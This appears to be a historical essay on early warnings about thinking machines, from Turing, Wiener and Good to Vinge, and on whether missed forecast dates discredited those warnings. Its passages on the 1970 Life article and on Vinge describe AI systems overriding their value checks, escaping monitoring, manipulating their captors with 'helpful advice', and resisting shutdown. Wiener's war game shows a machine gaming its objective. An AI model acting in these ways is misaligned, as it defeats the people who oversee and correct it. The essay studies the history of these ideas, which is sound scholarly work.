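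A loose date can easily become a reason not to worry, as it did for the philosopher Prinz (2013). He summarised Chalmers's time frame as a matter of centuries, with further decades for each later step, and concluded that superintelligence might be likely but was "not coming within our lifetimes". Chalmers had not said that. Prinz read "within centuries" as an estimate, when it was an outer limit. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, when some people alive in 2013 will still be living.

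But a date does not guarantee attention either. Good forecast his machine by 2000, only 35 years ahead, and Chalmers reports that academics largely failed to appreciate the essay at the time. Chalmers suspected that the idea had put them off because it seemed speculative. A precise year would not have changed that, and might have put them off more.

Wiener's article includes an argument that doesn't need a date. He wrote that, to ward off disaster, people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machines' performance. This applies to machines already in use, so an official can check this year whether the operators of a particular system understand its decisions before they take effect, and whether they could still stop it. If they couldn't, that is a reason to pay for more research or to slow the machine down, whatever anyone expects in 1994 or 2951.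 People who warn of an undated danger can also show a budget committee the gap between performance and understanding, since it exists now.

The answer works best if machines improve gradually. Good expected the transition to be very short, and Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. If so, people who had kept up with every machine would understand the last one before the jump but have no time to study the next. They would need to have prepared in advance, and to decide when to begin, they would need at least a rough idea of the date.

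## Why were the warnings rejected before any date had passed?

Critics who rejected the warnings between 1950 and 1965 could not cite a failed date, because every date that Turing, Wiener or Good had given or repeated for a thinking machine was 1970 or later. Most argued that a machine has no will of its own, or that nobody could build one as intelligent as a person. One critic did emphasize overdue forecasts, but he took them from people promoting artificial intelligence, not from those warning about it.

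### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, and called his piece a refutation. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued as follows:

1. A machine does not work by magic and has no will. Except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
2. Any intentions that a machine seems to have are the programmer's. Either the programmer specified them in advance, or the machine derived them from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules.
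3. The machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Wiener had already written in his article that many people "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He asked readers to reject that assumption. His own argument required only that a machine act before people understand what it is doing, not that it have a will.

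Samuel's first three points could all be true of the machine that Wiener feared. When the machine in Wiener's war game sacrifices its own side to win on points, it is following what Samuel would call a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's goal. But the programmer never thought of that intention and may not notice it until the machine has acted. Samuel's remark that a machine "is not a genie" doesn't answer Wiener either, because Wiener's point was that magic carries out requests literally, as does a machine that does only what it is told.

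The fourth point overlooks that a program can follow its programmer's rules exactly and still reach results the programmer did not foresee, as Samuel's checkers program did when it chose its own weights. Some researchers also held the view that Samuel thought nobody would want to accept. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, two of the founders of AI research, considered people no more and no less determinate than computers. They argued that genes program a person at birth and that the rest depends on how the person absorbs and uses experience.

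In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself wrote that the danger came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will or purpose. Samuel approved of most of that paper, but thought that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He called the fears "largely unjustified". He also observed that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised, but he used this as evidence that Wiener had misjudged what computers would be good for, not as a reason to dismiss the danger.

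### Whether people must understand what they build

Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about whether people would necessarily understand the machines they built. Samuel told *Fortune* that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine will have. People would therefore have to understand thinking better before they could build better machines. Burck adds that Samuel expected their control over a mechanical brain to grow with their understanding. Wiener also wanted understanding to keep pace with performance, but he did not think anything guaranteed it.

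Samuel's view was closer to Good's than this suggests. He expected that programs would one day instruct a machine to modify its own rules, program another machine, and even design and build a more powerful one. Good derived an intelligence explosion from this last step. Samuel thought it harmless because a person would first have to show the machine how to do it, and "as the great originator" (Burck's phrase) would necessarily stay on top.

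If Samuel was right that builders must understand a machine before they can build it, nobody could build a machine that no one understands. His checkers program only partly supports this claim, because he understood how it learned but did not know in advance what it would learn. Turing's schoolmaster would need to understand even less about the machine he taught.

Turing had answered an older version of Samuel's argument in his 1950 article. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He thought that denying this came from a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out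 what it does.

Some writers treated the lack of will as part of the meaning of "machine". *Can Machines Think*, a philosophical article, cites a dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will", and calls it useful even though behaviourists might consider it old-fashioned. Samuel was right by that definition that machines have no will, but the definition can't be used to predict what a particular device will do when someone switches it on.

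### Three fears in *Fortune*

Burck's article of October 1964 is a good sample of informed press opinion, because he had talked to or read most of the leading researchers and reported their disagreements. He did not mention Turing, Wiener or Good by name. He described three fears about computers: that they would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become clever enough to reduce people to a humiliating role, and that people would let them make decisions people ought to make themselves.

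Burck dealt with unemployment in a few lines, having discussed it earlier in the same series. He expected the computer to go down in history as the invention that kept the American economy growing at its long-run rate. Wiener had forecast the crisis in ten to twenty years, a period that, counted from 1949, still had five years to run. Burck mentioned no such forecast.

Burck's answer to the fear of inferiority relied mostly on Samuel, but he added examples of how hard it is to program creativity. One Californian group had sorted several thousand words into categories and programmed a computer with sentence patterns and rhyming rules. The computer filled the patterns with words chosen at random and produced grammatical nonsense such as "these obscure toilets shall squat". Burck thought that to make a computer write like Shakespeare, a programmer would first have to decide exactly what makes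 Shakespeare so good and then write it down as rules. In his view, the rules might be several times as long as the plays and take more talent to write than Shakespeare had.

This is a fair account of what it would take to write such rules by hand. It hardly applies to a machine that learns from examples, and Burck knew of one, Rosenblatt's Perceptron. He expected such devices to improve, but in the rest of his argument he assumed that a person must specify everything the machine does.

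The fear that people would leave their decisions to computers came closest to Wiener's warning. David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, had recently argued in *Science* that a computer's neat answers tempt people to treat special problems as routine calculations. Their example was a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical factors alone and ignores the ugliness the road may create. They also worried that military systems would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge.

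Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had worked on pattern recognition, gave Burck a reason for this fear. He agreed that computers lack human motives and deal only with situations the programmer anticipated. But he thought this was why they were dangerous as decision-makers, since a person is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances. If machines really thought as people do, Neisser said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. So a critic could accept everything Samuel said about the machine's lack of will and still agree with Wiener.

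Burck called Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided and complained that they drew it from "supposition and extrapolation" instead of experience. He nevertheless thought they had a valid point. He gave three reasons for not worrying too much:

- The warnings themselves were evidence that people would probably not overlook the danger.
- Military and computer experts were already studying the problems caused by the machines' speed.
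- A company that handed its responsibilities to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors.

The argument from competition works when the company that makes a bad decision also bears the consequences. It doesn't apply to push-button war, which Wiener considered the gravest danger, because no competitor can correct a missile launch. The first reason is even weaker, because a warning can prompt precautions only if people take it seriously. Its existence is therefore not a reason to take it less seriously.

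### The odds and the price of an artificial brain

Samuel admitted one apparent exception to his rule that the programmer stays in control. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this highly unlikely because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. According to Burck, he guessed that building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

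Taken literally, this is an absurdly small number. If each of about 190 million Americans independently had one chance in 100,000 of a coronary on a given night, the odds against all of them having one would be a 1 followed by 950 million zeros. Nobody could know that a feat of engineering was that unlikely, so Samuel presumably meant only that it would practically never happen. Good had by then drafted the essay in which he called an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 "more probable than not". The two men knew much the same research on artificial neural networks, yet their odds were far apart, which shows that the research gave little basis for estimating them.

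Burck also printed an estimate, which he attributed to others, that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, or a billion billion dollars. This was supposed to follow even at the very low prices of 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. It does not follow from the numbers in his article, which gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each:

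cells: 10¹⁰ × $0.05 = $0.5 billion

connections: 10¹⁰ × 100 × $0.01 = $10 billion

The total is $10.5 billion, about a hundred-millionth of the printed figure. Burck said some cells have as many as 10,000 connections. If every cell had that many, the total would be about $1 trillion, still only a millionth of the printed figure. The total would reach a quintillion dollars only if each of the 10 billion cells were connected to every other cell, which may be how somebody arrived at the number.

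The corrected total of $10.5 billion lies between Good's two estimates, $500 million in 1962 and $100 billion in his 1965 essay. Burck's price for the cells alone equals Good's 1962 figure. The total would have been an enormous expense, but the United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo moon programme. The printed figure made an artificial brain look unaffordable for any government, when at the correct price it would have looked like a very large public project.

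Both figures cover only the cost of the parts. Someone who had bought 10 billion artificial cells would still have had to know how to connect them, and Samuel's objection on this point was much stronger than the one about price. Burck conceded that fewer cells might reproduce some of the brain's functions, and that the odds of a tolerably "human" model would improve.

### What digital computers could never do

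In *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), Mortimer Taube, an American specialist in information retrieval, denied that thinking machines were feasible. He argued that computers can carry out only formal procedures, and that people do not translate or understand language by following such procedures. If he was right, there was nothing to warn about. The title of Science News' *Electronic Computers Are Not "Think" Machines* (1961) expresses a similar view.

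Taube thought thinking machines were impossible, but Samuel was building them and thought them safe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he may well have had Taube's subtitle in mind. The warnings therefore had two kinds of opponent, who could not both be right.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) gave a more detailed argument against feasibility. A digital computer, he wrote, needs its information as separate, unambiguous items, and everyday problems do not come in that form. In betting on horses, for example, a horse's age, jockey and past performance usually matter most, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A computer that checked every such possibility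 would never finish. If it excluded some in advance, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. A person, he argued, keeps such possibilities at the edge of awareness and notices when one matters.

Dreyfus found a similar problem in chess. To tell a computer what counts as "danger" to a piece, the programmer has to mention forced mates, the stage of the game and who is attacking. Some of these can only be defined by saying which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. Human players avoid this problem because they make the idea of danger only as precise as the current move requires.

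Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at simple formal tasks such as logic, but that tasks depending on context, such as understanding a natural language, were "totally intractable" for them. The success of language models at the imitation game has since counted heavily against this, because they run on digital computers. Dreyfus's conclusion was narrower than Taube's, because he left room for a different kind of machine, with the human brain as its only existing prototype. He quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose individual components would not have simple, easily described functions. Good expected something like that, an ultraparallel network of artificial neurons, which Dreyfus had not ruled out.

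### The forecasts that were late

Dreyfus was the one critic to use dates. He began with a talk that Simon gave in November 1957. Simon said that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
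- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Dreyfus admitted that it was too early for a definite test, with two years still to go, but he thought the signs were bad. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a chess program that lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, had praised another program for finding a proof in geometry that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credited the proof to Pappus, in about AD 300. In 1964 Simon told *Fortune* that he stood by his forecast. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess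 champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Some shorter forecasts had already run out by the time Dreyfus published.

| Forecaster | What he forecast | When it was due | Position in 1965, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifler, August 1957 | A device that reads a whole page at a glance | 1959 | Missed |
| Bar-Hillel, 1959 | A reliable and versatile print reader | About 1964 | None in sight |
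| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines proving interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | "Totally discredited" |
| Simon, 1957 | The four achievements listed above | November 1967 | Progress poor |

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a well-known sceptic about machine translation who collected other people's failed predictions, and his forecast for the print-reading machine repeated the best estimates he knew of. The other three forecasts came from people who worked on such programs and expected them to succeed. None of the four forecasts was about machines escaping control.

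Dreyfus attacked the researchers' optimism. He compared them to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. His bibliography of 43 items includes nothing by Turing or Good. It lists a short piece by Wiener, but Dreyfus mentions him in the argument only as someone the researchers' claims had misled. In 1959 Wiener had told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game, and Dreyfus quoted this as an example of how a myth had spread.

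Seymour Papert of M.I.T. later wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its chapter "Liars?" discusses whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties and implied that his prediction was almost realised, and includes a section headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". So the quarrel over dates was about whether AI researchers had been honest about their progress. Readers convinced by Dreyfus would also have had less reason to fear the machines, but only because they now doubted that a digital computer could become intelligent.

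### How Turing, Wiener and Good explained the resistance

Turing expected resistance and thought much of it came from pride. In his 1950 article, he suggested that the wish to believe in human superiority was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he said that taking thinking machines seriously would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced greatly since Galileo's time.

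Wiener blamed misunderstanding of what machines could do. When U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Some people had been so "bamboozled by the word 'machine'", he said, that they did not realise what machines could and could not do. A newspaper clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reports his views under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". The headline made it easy to answer him by saying that machines have no will, although his argument had never required them to have one.

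Good had met some technical objections to building an ultraintelligent machine, but on the danger he complained mainly that people seldom discussed it. In his 1965 essay, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

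## How did the press and later writers join dates to the warnings?

Two later texts put dates and warnings much closer together than Turing, Wiener or Good did. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a forecast that machines would match people in three to eight years, and warnings that people might never regain control of them. The magazine attributed both to Marvin Minsky, who denied making the forecast. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's remark about control and his forecast for the twentieth century as a single passage, although they are more than forty pages apart in Good's essay.

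### The robot in *Life*

In the *Life* article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built a wheeled robot with a camera and linked it to a computer in a nearby room. By his account, a scientist typed an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down the corridor at about four miles an hour and found the block in the fourth room it looked into. Its wheels were too small to climb the foot-high platform, so it pushed a ramp into place, drove up and knocked the block off.

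Darrach took the robot as proof that machines can think. He quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". On this forecast, the machine would arrive between 1973 and 1978 and reach incalculable power perhaps a year later. Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers and that many found it somewhat wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years", which would mean about 1985.

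The first warning comes two paragraphs after the forecast, where Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that man's limited mind "may not be able to control such immense mentalities". "Such" refers back to the machine in the forecast, so a reader could reasonably conclude that an uncontrollable machine might exist before 1980.

The full argument for danger comes later in the article:

1. Computers will write their own programs. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum had begun teaching a computer to do this for problems in chemistry, and Lederberg was convinced that it would work in any field.
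2. People will hand over more of their important decisions to computers, including economic planning, military strategy and diplomacy, because computers are faster and cheaper.
3. Programmers could make a computer test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could write one that overrides the test.
4. A computer that can program another will soon lead to one that can design a more intelligent computer, and so on. The results may be too complex for people to monitor.
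5. By then people will depend on the computers too heavily to switch them off.
6. If computers ever take control, people may therefore never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets", Minsky supposedly said.

Wiener's and Good's doubts about the power switch concerned operators who were unaware or unwilling. The fifth step adds the objection in *Life* that even alert and willing operators might not dare to use it. According to *Life*, switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Russians, about three years behind in AI, would have the United States at their mercy. The objection depends on what the machine controls, so it would also apply to a fairly stupid machine.

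The third step is weaker. Darrach wrote that there "need be no question of computer malice", only of creativity overcoming restraints. But he didn't explain why a computer that could override the test would do so.

None of the six steps includes a year, so the forecast affects only how soon people must prepare. Darrach reported that Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert believed people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society. The advice is sensible whatever the date, but a machine due in 1973 would have left almost no time to follow it.

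Many early forecasts put human-level AI quite close, but few mentioned possible danger, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The *Life* article was unusual because it included both a forecast that such AI would arrive very soon and a detailed warning.

### Did Minsky say it?

Muehlhauser collected the evidence against Darrach's quotations. Daniel Crevier reported in a 1993 history of AI that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, wrote that AI researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies". In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

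Bert Raphael, one of three men Darrach named as heads of the robot project, also disputed the opening scene. He told McCorduck that the team was switching computer systems while Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Some mistakes in the article can be confirmed without anyone's testimony. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that, with the right devices and basic instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months without any direction from the earth. Crevier judged that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

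The wrong names show that Darrach was careless, but he could still have quoted Minsky accurately. The testimony of Raphael and Minsky is stronger evidence against the quotation. Both had reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing article, but if Crevier is right, Minsky denied the forecast when it was new, before it had failed.

Minsky's published forecasts also allowed more time. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 years, that means 1992, fourteen years after the latest date in *Life*.

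Minsky's later account doesn't fit these texts very well either. In the 1997 interview he said he had believed in "realism", and he illustrated it with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this was from 1981, and Minsky wasn't allowing for four centuries when he expected most of the problem to be solved within a generation. His view in 1970 was probably closer to what he had published in 1967 than to either the magazine's version or his own recollection.

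A forecast as short as the one in *Life* would not have been unique. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started the AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. So Minsky might have said something similar in conversation, but Darrach's article is not good enough evidence that he did.

The same doubts apply to the warnings. According to McCorduck, Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural, in his rebuttal, and Raphael complained about many of them. A writer who rejects the three-to-eight-year forecast as an invention cannot safely attribute the line about pets, which comes from the same article, to Minsky.

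### What 67 computer scientists expected

A survey taken two years later, in 1972, gives a much better idea of what researchers thought. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reported that of the 67 computer scientists polled, 27 per cent expected machines to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later.

The forecast attributed to Minsky and the "15 years" given by his colleagues both fall in the shortest of these periods. At most 27 per cent of the respondents, or about 18 people, could have agreed with even the longer of the two. Darrach may have reported his conversations accurately but talked to unusually optimistic people. Even so, a reader of *Life* would have got a mistaken idea of the field, because Darrach wrote that everyone he checked with agreed there would be such a machine and cited no estimate longer than 15 years.

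Muehlhauser notes that the survey's respondents don't seem to have given their confidence levels. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, adds in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that Michie's paper gives few details about the method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the survey himself.

Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) contrasted the survey with the reputation of early AI forecasts for absurd optimism. In 2015, 43 years after the survey, almost three quarters of the answers had not been proved wrong. The middle group's 50-year limit passed in 2022, so only the 42 per cent who said more than 50 years have not been proved wrong.

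The survey also asked about the risk of a "takeover" by AI. AI Impacts reports that respondents were roughly divided between calling the risk negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer called it overwhelming. Only 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years. If 40 per cent called the risk substantial, for example, then at least 13 per cent of respondents must have done so without expecting such machines within 20 years. Any similar split would mean that some of these researchers took the danger seriously without thinking it was close.

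Other researchers thought such machines were far enough off that precautions could wait. In June 1972 ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machines with intelligence comparable to humans'. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a historical article about the meeting, reports that they said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their research on society, and that they put off precautions until machines were more capable. The article calls this disingenuous because the participants were worried about their funding and were already speculating about the future themselves.

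### Vinge's own date

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the abstract he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He called this event the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point. Vinge put a date of a few decades on the loss of control, which Turing, Wiener and Good had never done.

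Vinge knew that such dates had a poor record. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, so that his forecast wouldn't keep moving into the future. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, but this range runs to 2030.

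Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost the same. But he also thought the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would not come until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, 2030 looks rather early as an outer limit. He admitted that the Singularity might never happen if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most people believed.

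Vinge's reasons for expecting people to lose control don't depend on these dates. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also argued that a ban on such machines would fail because their economic and military advantages would lead someone else to build them first. Still, he wrote that he might be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

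### More than forty pages in an ellipsis

Vinge's quotation from Good starts with the definition of the ultraintelligent machine and continues through the intelligence explosion to the proviso about docility. Three dots separate the proviso from the twentieth-century forecast that follows it.

The dots in Vinge's quotation join two passages that are between 41 and 47 pages apart, according to the contents list of Good's essay. The remark about control is in section 2, between pages 33 and 37, and the forecast is in the conclusions, between pages 78 and 80. The whole of the subassembly theory comes between the two. Vinge marked the omission in the usual way, but he cited pages 31 to 88, which is the entire essay, so a reader couldn't tell how much he had left out.

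Vinge also cut his quotation of Good's forecast short, putting a full stop after "need make" with no ellipsis. A separate online selection from Good shows the missing text. Good had written that the machine would be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'", and that this would "transform society in an unimaginable way". Vinge's readers therefore didn't see that Good also predicted an enormous change in society, for better or worse.

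A reader of Vinge's version would probably believe that Good had put a date on the problem of control. In the essay, Good stated the proviso separately from his dated forecast. The belief is still partly justified. If the first machine will probably arrive by 2000, and control depends on whether that machine is docile, people will probably have to face the problem by then, though Good did not say that they would fail.

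Vinge's version also makes the date look like the conclusion of the argument, so someone who read it in 2001 could easily think the reasoning had failed at its last step. In Good's essay, the argument about control is complete more than forty pages before the forecast, and the forecast doesn't follow from it.

Vinge would have been surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005, so he must have expected Good's forecast to fail. He still wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway".

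Vinge added that Good did not pursue its "most disturbing consequences". This is fair to the 1965 essay, but in 1959 Good mentioned the extermination of the human race, and in 1970 he described how a machine might get rid of its opponents. Vinge cited neither text. He also left out the essay's opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building the machine early.

### What later copies kept

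Vinge allowed anyone to copy his essay verbatim and in full, and a typing mistake makes some of the copies easy to trace. He quotes Good as describing a machine that surpasses the intellectual activities of "any any man however clever". The Decoder's reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity* and a copy headed *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* both repeat the extra "any". A slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity*, corrects the mistake but still runs Good's two passages together.

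These are all copies of Vinge's essay, so they show that many people could have read the combined quotation, but not that other authors borrowed it. Authors who quoted Good in their own work cut the passage differently. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes the proviso but leaves out the date. *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), leaves out both. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that lists failed forecasts, quotes only the date.

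| Where the quotation appears | Intelligence explosion | Control proviso | Twentieth-century date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific American | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRI | Yes | No | No |
| Boys Who Cried AI | No | No | Yes |

In the book extract that Gizmodo published, Barrat complained that later writers nearly always drop the proviso and the opening line about survival. Without the proviso, "the last invention that man need ever make" sounds like an unconditional promise. MIRI's cut is surprising because the organisation was trying to reduce the risk that the proviso concerns.

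The website Boys Who Cried AI lists 2000 as the arrival date Good predicted and marks his forecast as closed, because the century ended with no machine that matched general human intelligence. Good called the arrival only "more probable than not", so one miss is weak evidence against his estimate. The compiler quoted only his prediction that someone would probably build the machine and left out his warning, though the site's name suggests a false alarm.

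## Did the missed dates discredit the warnings, and should they have?

The missed dates probably did the warnings some harm, mostly indirectly. By the early 1970s, failed forecasts had made AI researchers wary of discussing human-level machines, and therefore of discussing their dangers. But the best-known failed forecasts came from people promoting AI, and interest in Good's argument grew after his dates had passed. A missed date gives readers a reason to doubt that the machine is possible, but it is weak evidence about whether the machine would be dangerous.

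### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more grant applications for AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading the research and consulting about fifty people. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973) he found respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was far more critical of "building robots", by which he meant devices and programs that mimic human abilities without doing useful work.

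Lighthill wrote that discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field. He gave one general technical reason, the combinatorial explosion. A program that has to consider every combination of 20 facts faces about a million combinations, and with 40 facts it faces about a trillion. Programs that could handle a table-top of coloured blocks therefore failed on anything much larger, unless their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club.

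Lighthill admitted that it might seem fairer to judge robot research by its achievements than by its early hopes. He compared it with those hopes anyway, because some researchers were still making "wild predictions". In 1972, able and respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before relying on these.

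Lighthill gave less credence to the promises of a whole field, but his survey doesn't discuss whether machines might escape control. He consulted Good, along with Minsky, McCarthy and Michie, and the forecast for 2000 resembles the one in Good's 1965 essay, but Lighthill did not name the letter writers. Readers also can't trace the old predictions he had in mind because, as McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers.

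According to an overview published with its online text, the Lighthill report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funding body, which lasted almost a decade. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied at the time that what Lighthill called building robots was really basic research into how intelligent behaviour is possible. Lighthill and Sutherland were arguing over which research deserved money.

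### After 1973

Muehlhauser concluded from several histories of AI that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly, he thought, because many had learned from the failure of the field's earlier optimism. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from the growth of computing power.

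The count of three is suggestive, but the collection is a poor sample. Muehlhauser warned that it probably over-represents forecasts that were easy for its compilers to find. Because it counts forecasts, it would also omit a writer who warned about thinking machines without giving a year.

Researchers worried about their reputation. The AI scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that the field had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He added that researchers were defensive about this in public but privately proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas. If he was right about "always", the field's reputation was doubtful before its forecasts failed, and researchers had a reason to avoid talk of machines taking over whether or not anyone had missed a date.

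AI researchers did remember the failures. In 1982, during a new boom, Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that researchers were "being whipsawed by our history". He recalled that when money was hard to get, they had locked themselves into exaggerating more and more. Two years later McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that inflated expectations could cause an "AI Winter", a collapse of support for the field. Both men feared that AI's abilities would disappoint people again, and the passages Muehlhauser quotes from them don't mention machines escaping control.

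### Testing the claim that the dates were to blame

If missed dates discredited the warnings, critics should have cited the dates, attention should have fallen after the dates passed, and undated warnings should have fared better than dated ones.

Critics have cited missed dates, but usually to dispute new forecasts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did so in the *New York Times* in 2018, in a remark quoted in the title of a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Melanie Miller says, "As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades"* (2018), which gets her surname wrong. She had seen similar predictions of imminent human-level AI fail and was certain the latest ones would too, but her argument was about when the machines would come. Critics of the warnings themselves who wrote before 1966 had no failed date from Turing, Wiener or Good to cite. Even in 1981, Samuel did not dismiss the danger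 on the grounds that the factories Wiener had predicted were overdue.

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment is the exception, because he dated the crisis itself, placing it ten to twenty years after 1949. The columnist Ronald Bailey later dismissed the forecast because the unemployment never came. He was entitled to do so, because when a forecaster dates a harm, its failure to arrive on time counts directly against him.

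Experts also stopped discussing human-level machines too early for the missed dates to have been the cause. By 1973 none of the periods that the three men had given or repeated for a thinking machine had ended. The friends' forecast of master chess ran to 1985 and Good's earliest range to 1989, while Turing's date for the imitation game was the end of the century. Interest in Good's argument rose after the century ended without his machine. Chalmers developed the argument in 2010, as did Yudkowsky and colleagues. Faster computers may explain much of that revival, and interest might have grown even more without the failed forecast, so the revival doesn't prove that the failure did no harm.

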